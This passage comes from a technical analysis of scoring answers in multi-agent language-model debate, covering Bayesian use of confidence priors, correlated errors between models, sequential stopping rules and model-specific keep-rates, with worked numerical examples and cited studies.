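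This can easily happen with stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 100%, the odds are infinite and no number of revisions can lower them. A program that uses Bayes' rule therefore has to limit the confidence it accepts. Even with a limit of 99%, it would take five revisions in a row to bring an answer at that limit down to even odds, given the keep-rates above.

### When dropping the prior is justified

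That last example is the best argument for the posterior-dominant rule, which drops the prior. If the system instead used an overconfident agent's confidence as its prior, a few revisions could not correct the error.

The rule is correct when the prior signal does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the questions being asked. High confidence is then equally common among both, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and dropping it loses no information. If wrong agents tend to be more confident than right ones, taking the signal at face value is worse than dropping it.

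The measurements by Jiang and colleagues partly support dropping the prior. Even on problems that at least four of the six copies got right, the prior signals may contribute little to the 67–87% success rate, because a random pick would be right at least 67% of the time.

On the hardest problems, the weakest signal did worse than chance, but the strongest still helped. When only one copy was right, the strongest signal found it about 25% of the time with one model and 34% with the other, compared with 17% for a random pick. At the ratio of 1.6, this improves the odds by roughly as much as one retention for the first model and two for the second. The strongest signal contained information that the posterior-dominant rule discards, but a designer would have to know in advance which signal to trust. Choosing the best of three signals after seeing the results also makes that signal look somewhat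 better than it is.

These results are also hard to apply, because sorting problems by how many copies were right requires knowing the correct answer. For a new question, a system has only indirect signs of difficulty, such as how many different answers the agents gave, so it cannot simply use the prior on easy questions and drop it on hard ones.

Other systems rely on the opposite assumption. The method in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* lets one agent lead and calls in others only if the leader seems unsure. It measures uncertainty by the probability of the least probable token in the final answer and by how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens. If neither measure crosses its threshold, the system returns the leader's answer without debate. The supporting theory assumes that the leader is never more likely to be right when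 it is less certain. Where that holds, dropping the prior after one challenge wastes information the system already has.

A designer can also try to improve the signal before deciding whether to drop it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a way to train models to state more accurate confidence. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward is log w when an answer is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong, where w is the stated confidence as a fraction. If a certain kind of answer is right 60% of the time, a model earns the highest average reward by stating 60%. Stating 95% earns more on the right answers but loses more than that on the wrong ones.

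A signal is calibrated if answers with a stated confidence of 60% are right 60% of the time, and likewise for other values. Calibration solves much of the problem that the posterior-dominant rule addresses. If confidence is unrelated to correctness on some set of questions, a calibrated system gives every answer the same probability, the average accuracy on that set. Bayes' rule then ranks agents by their debate records alone, without a special rule to drop the prior. This works only if the calibration questions resemble those the system will face. Calibration on easy questions would leave the system overconfident on hard ones.

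If an agent's confidence is uninformative, the estimate should start from the average accuracy on similar questions rather than from even odds. In the tests on Humanity's Last Exam, only about 14% of the majority answers before debate were right with either model. With the example keep-rates, an answer that starts with a 14% chance of being right reaches 29% after being kept twice and 40% after being kept three times. It is still more likely to be wrong than right, even though its survival rate is 1.

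### The prior signal's remaining influence

The prior signal still determines which agent goes first, and this order can have a large effect. For example, if a right agent keeps its answer in 80% of challenges and a wrong agent in 50%, their chances of surviving two independent challenges are 64% and 25%.

| Agent tested first | System accepts the right answer | System accepts the wrong answer | Neither passes |
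|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Wrong agent | 48% | 25% | 27% |

Testing the right agent first raises the chance of accepting its answer by 16 percentage points. On questions where wrong agents are more confident than right ones, the prior signal causes the wrong agents to be tested first. A random order would do better on those questions, even though the survival rates no longer include confidence scores.

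The prior signal also helps choose the challengers, so an error in it can affect both which models are tested and how hard the tests are.

SVR-MAD also ranks the stated confidence of unchallenged agents against the survival rates of challenged ones, although the two numbers mean different things. A confidence of 0.5 means an even chance of being right, while a survival rate of 0.5 means the agent kept its answer in three out of four challenges.

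Suppose an agent starts with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.60 and keeps its answer in three of four challenges. With the example keep-rates, the probability that its answer is right rises to 71%. But its score under the posterior-dominant rule falls from 0.60 to 0.50, below that of an unchallenged agent with a confidence of 0.55. Scoring every agent by its estimated probability of being right would put challenged and unchallenged agents on the same scale. An unchallenged agent's estimate would be its prior.

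### Giving the prior a fixed weight

The simplest compromise treats the prior signal as a fixed number of imaginary challenges:

score = (n₀p₀ + r)/(n₀ + D),

where p₀ is the agent's prior signal on a scale from 0 to 1 and n₀ is the prior strength. Before any challenges, the score is p₀. As challenges accumulate, it moves smoothly towards r/D. Setting n₀ to zero gives the posterior-dominant rule on a scale from 0 to 1.

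With n₀ = 2, an agent that started at 95% and kept its answer in one of two challenges scores 0.725. An agent with the same record that started at 55% scores 0.525.

In the earlier example with six copies, this formula would keep the same order of receivers but change one challenger. After its first two challenges, Agent 1's score falls to 0.725 instead of 0. Agent 1 is therefore still one of the two highest-scoring opponents when Agent 4 later becomes the receiver, and it replaces Agent 3 as a challenger.

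No value of n₀ is obviously right. For hypothesis tests, Kass and Wasserman favoured a prior that contains as much information as a single observation, which would suggest setting n₀ to 1. This choice is also a convention, but it ensures that two real challenges outweigh the prior.

The formula averages a chance of being right with a rate of keeping answers, so its result is still only useful for ranking answers and is not the probability that an answer is right. To estimate θ properly, the designer would replace p₀ with the keep-rate it implies, p₀a + (1 − p₀)b. With the example keep-rates, a confidence of 95% implies a keep-rate of 0.785, and a confidence of 55% implies 0.665. A fixed n₀ is a bigger limitation because it gives confidence the same weight on every question, including the ones where it is misleading.

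### Discounting a prior that conflicts with the outcomes

In describing work on priors for clinical trials with two possible outcomes, Cook explains that a prior's robustness depends on how fast its influence fades as data arrive. A prior with fixed strength n₀ makes up n₀/(n₀ + D) of the score after D outcomes, whether or not those outcomes agree with it. Statisticians have developed priors that lose influence faster when the data disagree with them.

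A power prior raises the evidence behind the prior to a power δ between 0 and 1. If an agent has 45 retentions and 5 revisions from earlier questions, setting δ to 0.1 makes them count as 4.5 and 0.5. The same idea applied to the odds that an answer is right gives

posterior odds = (prior odds)^δ × likelihood ratio of the debate outcomes.

The next table shows the two agents from before, each with two retentions.

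| δ | Prior of 1/6 becomes | Prior of 5/6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full prior) | 34% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 85% |
| 0 (no prior) | 72% | 72% |

The last row shows a danger of this version. Setting δ to zero replaces the prior with even odds, which makes an unlikely answer look good. It is safer to shrink the prior towards the average accuracy on similar questions:

prior odds after discounting = base odds × (prior odds/base odds)^δ,

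where the base odds come from that average.

A fixed δ stays the same even when the debate outcomes contradict the prior. The designer can lower it when that happens, or treat it as another unknown and estimate it. But two or three outcomes contain very little information about δ, so the estimate would mostly reflect the designer's assumptions about it.

A robust mixture prior has a built-in response to conflict. It combines an informative prior with a vague one:

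mixture prior = (1 − ε) × informative prior + ε × vague prior,

where ε is the chance that the informative prior is misleading. After each outcome, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever of the two predicted it better.

For example, suppose an agent's past behaviour suggests a keep-rate of about 0.9, which the designer describes with a Beta(18, 2) distribution. The vague prior is flat, and ε is 0.2. If the agent then keeps its answer three times out of three, the weight on the vague prior falls from 20% to 8%, and the estimated keep-rate is 0.90. If the agent instead revises its answer all three times, the weight on the vague prior rises to 96%, and the estimate falls to 0.22, compared with 0.78 without the mixture. The mixture therefore largely discards the Beta(18, 2) prior only when the outcomes conflict with it, whereas the posterior-dominant rule discards it in both cases.

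When the question is only whether one answer is right, the mixture reduces to a weighted average of two probabilities, which limits how extreme the prior can be. If an agent is 99.9% confident in its answer but revises it in all three of its challenges, Bayes' rule with the stated confidence as the prior still gives the original answer a 98% chance of being right. With ε at 0.2 and a vague prior of 50%, the starting probability is 89.9%, and the three revisions lower it to 36%. The mixture protects against overconfident agents almost as well as dropping the prior does, and it keeps some of the information when confidence is moderate. The designer still has to choose ε, and the vague prior should again be the average accuracy if that is far from 50%.

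### Learning the weights from labelled questions

With a set of questions whose right answers are known, a designer can measure how much weight the prior deserves. One way is logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that an answer is right from a weighted sum:

log-odds of being right = k₀ + k₁L + k₂r + k₃c.

L is the log-odds of the agent's stated confidence, r and c are the numbers of times it kept and revised its answer, and the regression finds the four weights that best predict which answers were right. If the confidence were perfectly calibrated and the example keep-rates applied, k₀ would be 0, k₁ would be 1, k₂ would be 0.47 and k₃ would be −0.92. If confidence were useless, k₁ would be close to 0 and k₀ would account for the average accuracy.

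The fitted value of k₁ therefore directly tests the posterior-dominant rule. A value near zero would support dropping the prior, and a clearly positive value would show that the prior adds information beyond the debate record. The hundreds of questions on which Jiang and colleagues tested SVR-MAD could provide a first estimate of k₁. The six agents on a question are not independent cases, so the margin of error should depend mainly on the number of questions.

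With an extra term, regression can also let the weight of a retention depend on the agent's confidence, which simple multiplication ignores. Kumaran's finding that confidence partly measures a model's commitment to its answer suggests that confident agents may keep even their wrong answers unusually often. Suppose confident agents keep 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, while hesitant agents keep 70% and 35%. A retention then multiplies the odds by 1.2 for a confident agent and by 2 for a hesitant one. After two retentions, a confident agent that starts at 5/6 reaches 88% instead of 93%, and a hesitant one that starts at 1/6 reaches 44% instead of 34%. Another term could let the weight of confidence depend on the number of different opening answers, a sign of difficulty that is available to the system.

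Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested a related way of fitting weights. They used 30 pairs of open models across five question sets, with one round of debate. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level before and after the debate. They first calibrated the confidence levels on labelled questions. An agent's new answer then replaced its old one only if the log-odds of the agent's confidence rose by more than a fitted threshold.

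The system then combined the two agents' remaining answers. If the agents agreed, it added the log-odds of their confidence levels. If they disagreed, it chose the more confident agent's answer and subtracted the smaller log-odds from the larger. It multiplied the result by a discount w, also fitted on labelled questions, because the agents' evidence overlaps. For example, if two agents agree with confidence levels of 80% and 70%, their combined confidence is 90% without the discount and 81% with w at 0.65, the median fitted value. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases.

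Elahi and colleagues tested the combined confidence by removing answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. The combination beat ordinary debate, which used only the answer and confidence after the exchange, by a median of 8.4 percentage points when confidence came from token probabilities and 5.0 points when the models stated it.

Most of this gain did not require a debate. When Elahi and colleagues combined only the two agents' opening answers and confidence levels, the median result was 0.08 points worse with token probabilities and 0.45 points worse with stated confidence. When they kept the debate but chose the more confident agent without combining the two confidence levels, the losses were 4.1 and 2.1 points. Calibrated information from before a debate can therefore be very useful, and these results are the strongest evidence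 here against discarding it by default. But the evidence is indirect, because the system used confidence after the debate and did not count retentions.

The effect on the answers themselves was less uniform. It was measured by weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for each answer category. On college-level MMLU questions, ordinary debate, which relies only on what agents say after debating, scored 4.4 points higher than the best single agent. The combined method gained 1.9 points with token probabilities and 3.4 with stated confidence. On the other four question sets, ordinary debate lowered the score by 3 to 8 points, while the combined method ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3.

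Fitting the weights requires labelled questions similar to those the system will face. Elahi and colleagues had only 195 for MMLU but more than 2,000 for another set, and they pulled the fitted parameters towards neutral values to avoid fitting noise. A designer with only a few dozen labelled questions would probably do better with a calibrated prior, a limit on extreme confidence and rough estimates of a and b than with a regression with many terms.

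## Dependent debates, selection and early stopping

With the example keep-rates of a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, one retention multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.6. For k retentions to multiply them by 1.6^k, three things must be true:

- Among answers that are right, the outcome of one challenge gives no information about the outcome of the next, and the same holds among answers that are wrong. Statisticians call this conditional independence.
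- The keep-rates are the same on every question and don't drift from one challenge to the next.
- The challengers are equally hard to resist.

Copies of one model probably break all three conditions. They learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes and offer the same arguments. In the worked example with six copies, Agent 4 won by keeping its answer of 18 against Agents 2 and 3, which had both answered 12. If both had made the same mistake, Agent 4 only had to detect it once. In the extreme case, every challenger repeats one argument and the receiver always reacts to it the same way. Then k retentions provide no more evidence than one, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 whether k is 2 or 20.

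Keep-rates that vary between questions can do even more damage. Suppose agents always keep right answers 80% of the time. On half of the questions, the wrong answer is a misconception that all the copies share, and agents keep it 90% of the time. On the other half it is a careless slip, and they keep it 10% of the time. The average b is still 0.5, so one retention multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.6. But a right answer survives three challenges 51% of the time and a wrong one 36.5%, a ratio of only 1.4. After six retentions the ratio is slightly below 1, because nearly all the wrong answers that last that long are shared misconceptions.

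In this example, the challenges are independent once the question is fixed, and they become dependent only because the kind of question is unknown.

### Counting dependent challenges

A common correction replaces the number of challenges with a smaller, effective number:

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two challenges, among answers that are all right or all wrong. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. Three challenges at ρ = 0.5 count as 3/2 = 1.5, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ = 2. Three retentions then multiply the odds by about 1.6^1.5 = 2.0, compared with 4.1 if they were independent.

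*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that this formula is exact for numerical reports whose errors are normally distributed and all equally correlated. It is an approximation for retentions and revisions. Suppose that half the time all three challengers make the same argument and get the same reaction, and the other half the outcomes are independent. The correlation is then 0.5 and the exact ratio is 2.1, so the formula is accurate. It is inaccurate in the misconception example, where only the outcomes for wrong answers are correlated. Using their correlation of 0.64 gives a ratio of 1.9, but the true ratio is 1.4.

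Reading the arguments may not reveal how dependent they are. Bara considers two reports that agree, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the sources are independent, the shared claim is 84.5% likely to be true. If one copied the other, it is 70% likely. The reports can be identical in both cases. Bara also tested a program that groups reports by similar wording. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. Two challengers that phrase their objections differently may therefore be making the same objection.

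Measuring whole records is safer because it doesn't require the challenges to be independent. On questions with known answers, a designer can count how often right and wrong answers survive all k challenges and use the ratio of those two rates. The result applies only to similar questions, models and values of k.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies measured correlations between models' errors. These are only an indirect guide to ρ, the correlation between challenge outcomes, but they show that a second model's answers are rarely independent of the first's.

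Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

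Copies of one model can make even more similar errors. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles: a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, so the three agents were equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents. Judging by text similarity, their second-round arguments also added little to the first round.

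In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. After debate, a large group's answers were only as varied as those of 1.2 to 1.8 agents, depending on the questions. This count exaggerates how much evidence the group has lost, because it also falls when agents agree on the right answer. On hard arithmetic problems, debate itself raised the paper's measure of agreement from 0.51 to 0.78. A challenger that has already taken part in such a debate would be a less independent critic than one that still holds its opening view.

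How much mixing model families helps depends on the measure. In the same debates, combining three families raised the equivalent number of agents to between 1.8 and 2.9. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a smaller benefit. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families (8.9% rather than 9.8%), and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher.

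The reason is that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions by chance alone. An error correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore matter as much as choosing a less similar one. The two aims may conflict, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

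Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not remove its typical error on that question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, a model's repeated answers were almost uncorrelated after accounting for the question and the model's average error on it. But answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, because the models erred in the same direction on the same questions. Thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers.

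Even an accurate average correlation can miss cases where every model fails. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The gap rests on only 17 problems, but like the misconception example, it suggests that every available challenger can fail on the same few questions.

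### Giving several agents a chance to pass

Even if all the challenges are independent, testing many agents gives wrong answers many chances to be accepted. Suppose six agents each give a different answer, and only one is right. The system tests them in random order and accepts the first one that keeps its answer through C challenges.

A right agent passes with probability A = 0.8^C and a wrong one with probability B = 0.5^C. The right agent is equally likely to be in any of the six places in the order. If i wrong agents come before it, the system reaches it only if all of them fail, which has probability (1 − B)^i. So the system accepts the right answer with probability

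(A/6) × [1 + (1 − B) + … + (1 − B)⁵] = A(1 − (1 − B)⁶)/(6B).

The probability that no candidate passes is (1 − A)(1 − B)⁵, and in all remaining cases the system accepts a wrong answer. For C = 2, A is 0.64 and B is 0.25. The system then accepts the correct answer with probability 0.64 × 0.822/1.5 = 35%, no candidate passes with probability 0.36 × 0.237 = 9%, and the system accepts a wrong answer in the other 56% of cases.

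| Retentions required (C) | Accepts the right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 73% | 1% | 26% |
| 2 | 35% | 56% | 9% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 37% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 22% | 43% | 61% |

Each wrong agent passes two challenges only 25% of the time, but there are five wrong agents, and any of them could pass. A stricter test mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. When there is no answer, SVR-MAD holds a vote in which each agent contributes the answer it gave most often after its challenges. With five of the six agents wrong, that vote is unlikely to find the right answer unless the challenges have led several agents to change their answers.

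Dependence between debates makes the result worse. With the mixture of misconceptions and slips described above, a rule that requires three retentions accepts the right answer 31% of the time and a wrong one 44% of the time.

The table describes a hard question, and SVR-MAD usually stops before every agent has had a turn. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 5.3 to 8.9 challenges per question in their four settings, or roughly two to four receivers at two or three challenges per turn. A useful prior signal would also give a better order than the random one.

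### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a standard method in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting evidence, the sequential probability ratio test. For a debate, the designer first chooses two tolerated error rates: e₁, the chance of accepting an answer that is wrong, and e₂, the chance of rejecting one that is right. After each challenge, the system multiplies the likelihood ratio by the factor for a retention or a revision (1.6 or 0.4 with the example keep-rates). It then

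- accepts the answer if the ratio is at least (1 − e₂)/e₁,
- rejects the answer if the ratio is at most e₂/(1 − e₁),
- runs another challenge otherwise.

If both tolerated error rates are 5%, the system accepts an answer when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Every accepted record is then at least 19 times as probable for a right answer as for a wrong one, so a right answer is at least 19 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The actual error rates can differ slightly from the chosen ones, because each outcome moves the ratio in a jump that may overshoot the threshold.

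With the example keep-rates, an answer passes after being kept seven times in a row and fails after being revised four times in a row. Mixed records take longer, and the average is a dozen challenges or more. Pairwise debate among six agents can't normally provide evidence this strong.

SVR-MAD's strict rule accepts an answer only if the agent makes no revision in C challenges, without first setting tolerated error rates. With C = 2, it accepts 25% of wrong answers (e₁) and rejects 36% of right ones (e₂). Wald's thresholds for these rates are 2.56 and 0.48. Both tests accept an answer after two retentions and reject it if the first challenge produces a revision. If a retention is followed by a revision, the strict rule rejects the answer, but Wald's test continues because the ratio, 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, is still between the thresholds. Continuing raises the share of right answers accepted from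 64% to 73%, and the share of wrong ones from 25% to 29%.

The difference grows as the designer demands more certainty. Requiring an answer to go through five challenges without a revision accepts only 3% of wrong answers but rejects 67% of right ones. Wald's test can keep both error rates near 5% if enough independent challenges are available.

Its error rates apply to each answer separately, so the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer still grows with the number of wrong answers. If each of five wrong answers has a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 23% of the time. A designer who wants accepted answers to be right 95% of the time must also account for the prior odds. An answer that starts with a 1/6 chance of being right needs a likelihood ratio of 95 to raise its odds from 1:5 to 19:1.

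### Stopping once the record looks good

Stopping early does not distort a correctly calculated Bayesian posterior. The system bases its decision to stop only on outcomes it has already seen. Given those outcomes, it is equally likely to stop whether the answer is right or wrong, so the decision adds no evidence and its probability cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

The posterior does have to include every agent's record, including those that failed. In the six-agent example with C = 2, if the first agent tested passes, its answer has a 34% chance of being right. If the first five fail and the sixth passes, the chance is 52%, since the failures count against its rivals. Averaged over all acceptances, the probability is 38%, which matches the share of accepted answers that are right. The posterior is accurate, but the system still accepts a wrong answer 56% of the time. To lower that error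 rate, the designer has to change when the system stops.

Early stopping can inflate an uncorrected survival rate. Suppose an agent keeps its answer in half of its challenges, so its long-run survival rate is 0. The system challenges it up to five times but stops as soon as the rate is above 0. The agent reaches a positive rate 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the system always ran all five challenges. Its average rate when the system stops is 0.42.

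The strict rule prevents this error because one revision disqualifies an agent, but a version with a lower acceptance threshold would be vulnerable to it. A Bayesian calculation that wrongly treats dependent challenges as independent would also be vulnerable, because it gives too much weight to a run of retentions, and a rule that stops at high scores selects those runs.

### Testing the current leader

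SVR-MAD always challenges the agent with the highest score, but the top score in a group is often partly due to luck. If six agents each face two challenges and have a 50% chance of keeping their answer in each, there is an 82% chance that at least one agent keeps its answer both times.

Choosing the leader for further tests also biases the average record downward. Suppose two agents each keep their answers half the time, and a kept answer counts as 1 and a changed answer as −1, so that each agent's true survival rate is 0. The system challenges each agent once, then challenges the leader again, choosing at random if they are tied. The leader's survival rate averages 0.5 when it is selected and 0.25 after the extra challenge, but the final average across both agents is −0.125. This average is below 0 because the extra challenge tends to pull a lucky leader's rate back toward 0, while an unlucky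 agent that trails gets no chance to improve its record.

Ruling out agents that failed early is risky, because an agent that drops to the bottom after one unlucky revision may never get another turn. The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the leader's keep-rate is to choose the leader using one set of challenges and score it only on new ones, but this requires more challenges. A full probability model avoids the need for extra challenges by using all the records together, but it must also account for the changing strength of the challengers, since SVR-MAD chooses those by score too.

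### Stopping rules for repeated sampling

The stopping problem is simpler for systems that ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, note that this method often uses 40 to 64 samples per question, and they apply Wald's test to stop sooner. The samples are independent once the question is fixed, a condition that debates usually violate.

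If only two answers are possible and the model gives its more common one with a known probability p, the test reduces to counting. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the required lead as

log((1 − δ)/δ)/log(p/(1 − p)), rounded up,

where δ is the tolerated error. With p = 0.7 and δ = 5%, sampling stops when one answer is four ahead.

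In practice p is unknown. Adaptive-Consistency, a popular method, puts a flat Beta prior on p and stops sampling when the probability that the leading answer is the more common of the top two is high enough. After n identical answers and no others, that probability is 1 − 0.5^(n + 1), which is 75% after one sample and 97% after four. A Dirichlet distribution extends the calculation to any number of answers.

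The flat prior can make the stated probability misleading. Huang and colleagues simulated a model that gives its most common answer 50% of the time, its second 20%, and six others less often. With a 70% target, the Beta rule stopped after a single sample and found the most common answer only 50.4% of the time. With a 95% target, it found it 99.5% of the time but used 24.6 samples on average. A rule given the probabilities, but not which answer had which, reached 96.2% with 12.1 samples. Tracking only the counts of the top two answers and the total for the rest worked almost as well.

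A system can learn typical probabilities from earlier questions. With probabilities learned this way, Huang and colleagues' rule needed only one sample to meet the 95% target for two of the three models tested on a set of commonsense questions, because those models were so consistent. The Beta rule used more than five. Other methods use no prior. *CITE* (2026) presents a test that limits false certifications no matter when the user stops, even if the user checks after every sample. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a related method that certifies an answer only if it has an absolute majority, whereas CITE requires only that the answer be more common than each rival.

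All these rules estimate which answer a model gives most often, and that answer can be wrong. On the commonsense questions, the most common answer was right 87.6% of the time, and more sampling can't correct the other 12.4%. The right answer was among the top two 93.3% of the time.

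## Comparing models that differ in how readily they yield

In every test of SVR-MAD, the six agents were copies of one model, so they were about equally ready to change their answers. A panel of different models is harder to score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some models may change their answers too readily while others resist strong counterarguments, but the survival rate counts a kept answer the same whichever model kept it.

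### How much models differ

Li and colleagues screened 14 models with scripted challenges before running their debates. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and then faced eight challenges to each answer. The challenges used four strengths of counterargument, each with and without a claim that most other experts agreed. A model's flip rate is the share of challenges after which it changed its answer.

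| Family | Models tested | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.113 |
| Google | 2 | 0.288 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.346 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.450 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 1 | 0.469 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 | 0.699 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.774 |

Four of these averages are each based on a single model, so the table is weak evidence about the companies. Models from one company can also differ a lot. In an earlier run of the screen, GPT-5.4 had a flip rate of 0.121 and GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 0.337.

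A model's flip rate can also vary between runs. Qwen3-8B scored 0.61 in the earlier run and 0.34 in a later one. The rate also depends on the kind of pressure. Qwen3-Plus is much less stable than GPT-4o when it reconsiders alone, but when Hao and colleagues had three of four anonymous peers back a wrong answer, it was 2.1 percentage points less likely than GPT-4o to give up a right one.

The earlier run also separated right first answers from wrong ones, so we can calculate a, the rate at which a model keeps right answers, and b, the rate at which it keeps wrong ones. These figures are for challenges that did not claim others agreed.

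| Model | Keeps right answers (a) | Keeps wrong answers (b) | Retention multiplies odds by | Revision multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.32 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded more often than Gemini 3 Flash, but it was much better at yielding when it was wrong, so its keeping an answer is stronger evidence that the answer is right. Llama-3.1-8B changed most of its answers, right or wrong, so whether it kept an answer under challenge is almost no evidence of whether the answer was right. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B kept wrong answers more often than right ones, so when either model keeps an answer, that is evidence against the answer. The other 13 models in this run kept right answers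 more often.

These keep-rates may not carry over to a real debate. Most of the scripted challenges argued for a randomly chosen wrong option, even when the model's answer was already wrong. Only the strongest challenge argued for the right option in that case. A challenger with the right answer and a good argument for it would probably lower b.

### Equal scores, unequal evidence

Suppose model A keeps 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, while model B keeps 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Each faces two independent challenges. Model A keeps its answer both times, and model B keeps its answer once and revises it once.

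| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Two retentions | One retention, one revision |
| Survival rate | 1 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | (0.9/0.85)² = 1.12 | (0.6/0.2) × (0.4/0.8) = 1.5 |
| Probability of being right, from 50% | 53% | 60% |

A's survival rate is at the top of the scale and B's is in the middle, but B's original answer is now more likely to be right. When B keeps its answer once, the odds that the answer is right triple. A would have to keep its answer 20 times in a row to provide as much evidence.

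A strict acceptance rule makes the problem worse. If the system accepts any answer that survives two challenges, A's answers pass 81% of the time when they are right and 72% when they are wrong, while B's pass 36% of the time when right and 4% when wrong. If each model is right half the time, the system will accept A's answers far more often, but an accepted answer from A is right 53% of the time, compared with 90% for B.

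Subtracting each model's average survival rate would not solve this problem. A designer can calculate that average without knowing any right answers, but it combines the cases where the model is right with those where it is wrong, so it can't show whether the model yields less readily when it is right.

### Agents that never yield

An agent that keeps every answer has a = b = 1 and a survival rate that is always 1, so the fact that it kept an answer is no evidence that the answer is correct. Under SVR-MAD's strict rule, the system would accept its answer the first time it faced enough challengers, whether or not the answer was correct.

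Using the survival rate as a training reward, or to choose which models to include, would favour models that rarely change their answers, since that is the easiest way for an agent to raise its score. It would also remove the corrections that make debate useful. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their flip rates, writing that a model that is hard to talk out of right answers and equally hard to correct is "not safer in deployment, only more rigid".

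Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encouraged agents to think independently, giving it in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, switches from wrong to right by 2.1 points, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5 points. The prompt would therefore have raised the agents' survival rates with no detectable change in accuracy.

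### Weighting agents by past accuracy

A designer could measure a and b for each agent on questions with known answers, but this takes a lot of data. If an agent is right on 70% of 25 questions, there are only seven or eight wrong answers from which to estimate b. If b is near one half, the standard error is about 0.18. Overall accuracy is easier to estimate, with a standard error of about 0.09, because all 25 questions count towards it.

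In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a statistical model of this kind of track record for observers who make different errors. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, the model gives each rater a fixed confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible truth. For example, an agent might answer "yes" 90% of the time when the truth is yes, 50% when it is maybe and 10% when it is no. Its "yes" multiplies the odds of yes against no by 9, but the odds of yes against maybe by only 1.8.

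A simpler version, the one-coin model, describes each agent by a single reliability p, the probability that it gives the right answer. It assumes that when the agent is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the K − 1 wrong options.

In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush worked out how to weight such agents when a question has two options. Each vote should have the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and the answer with the larger total wins. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the two weaker agents disagree with the stronger one, the stronger one wins, and its answer has an 80% chance of being right. A majority vote would choose the other answer.

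Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to K options, where the weight becomes log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)). They prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average if the agents' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. They also show that a plain majority vote is optimal when the agents are equally accurate. Track records can therefore improve a vote only if the panel's members differ, so they don't help with six copies of one model.

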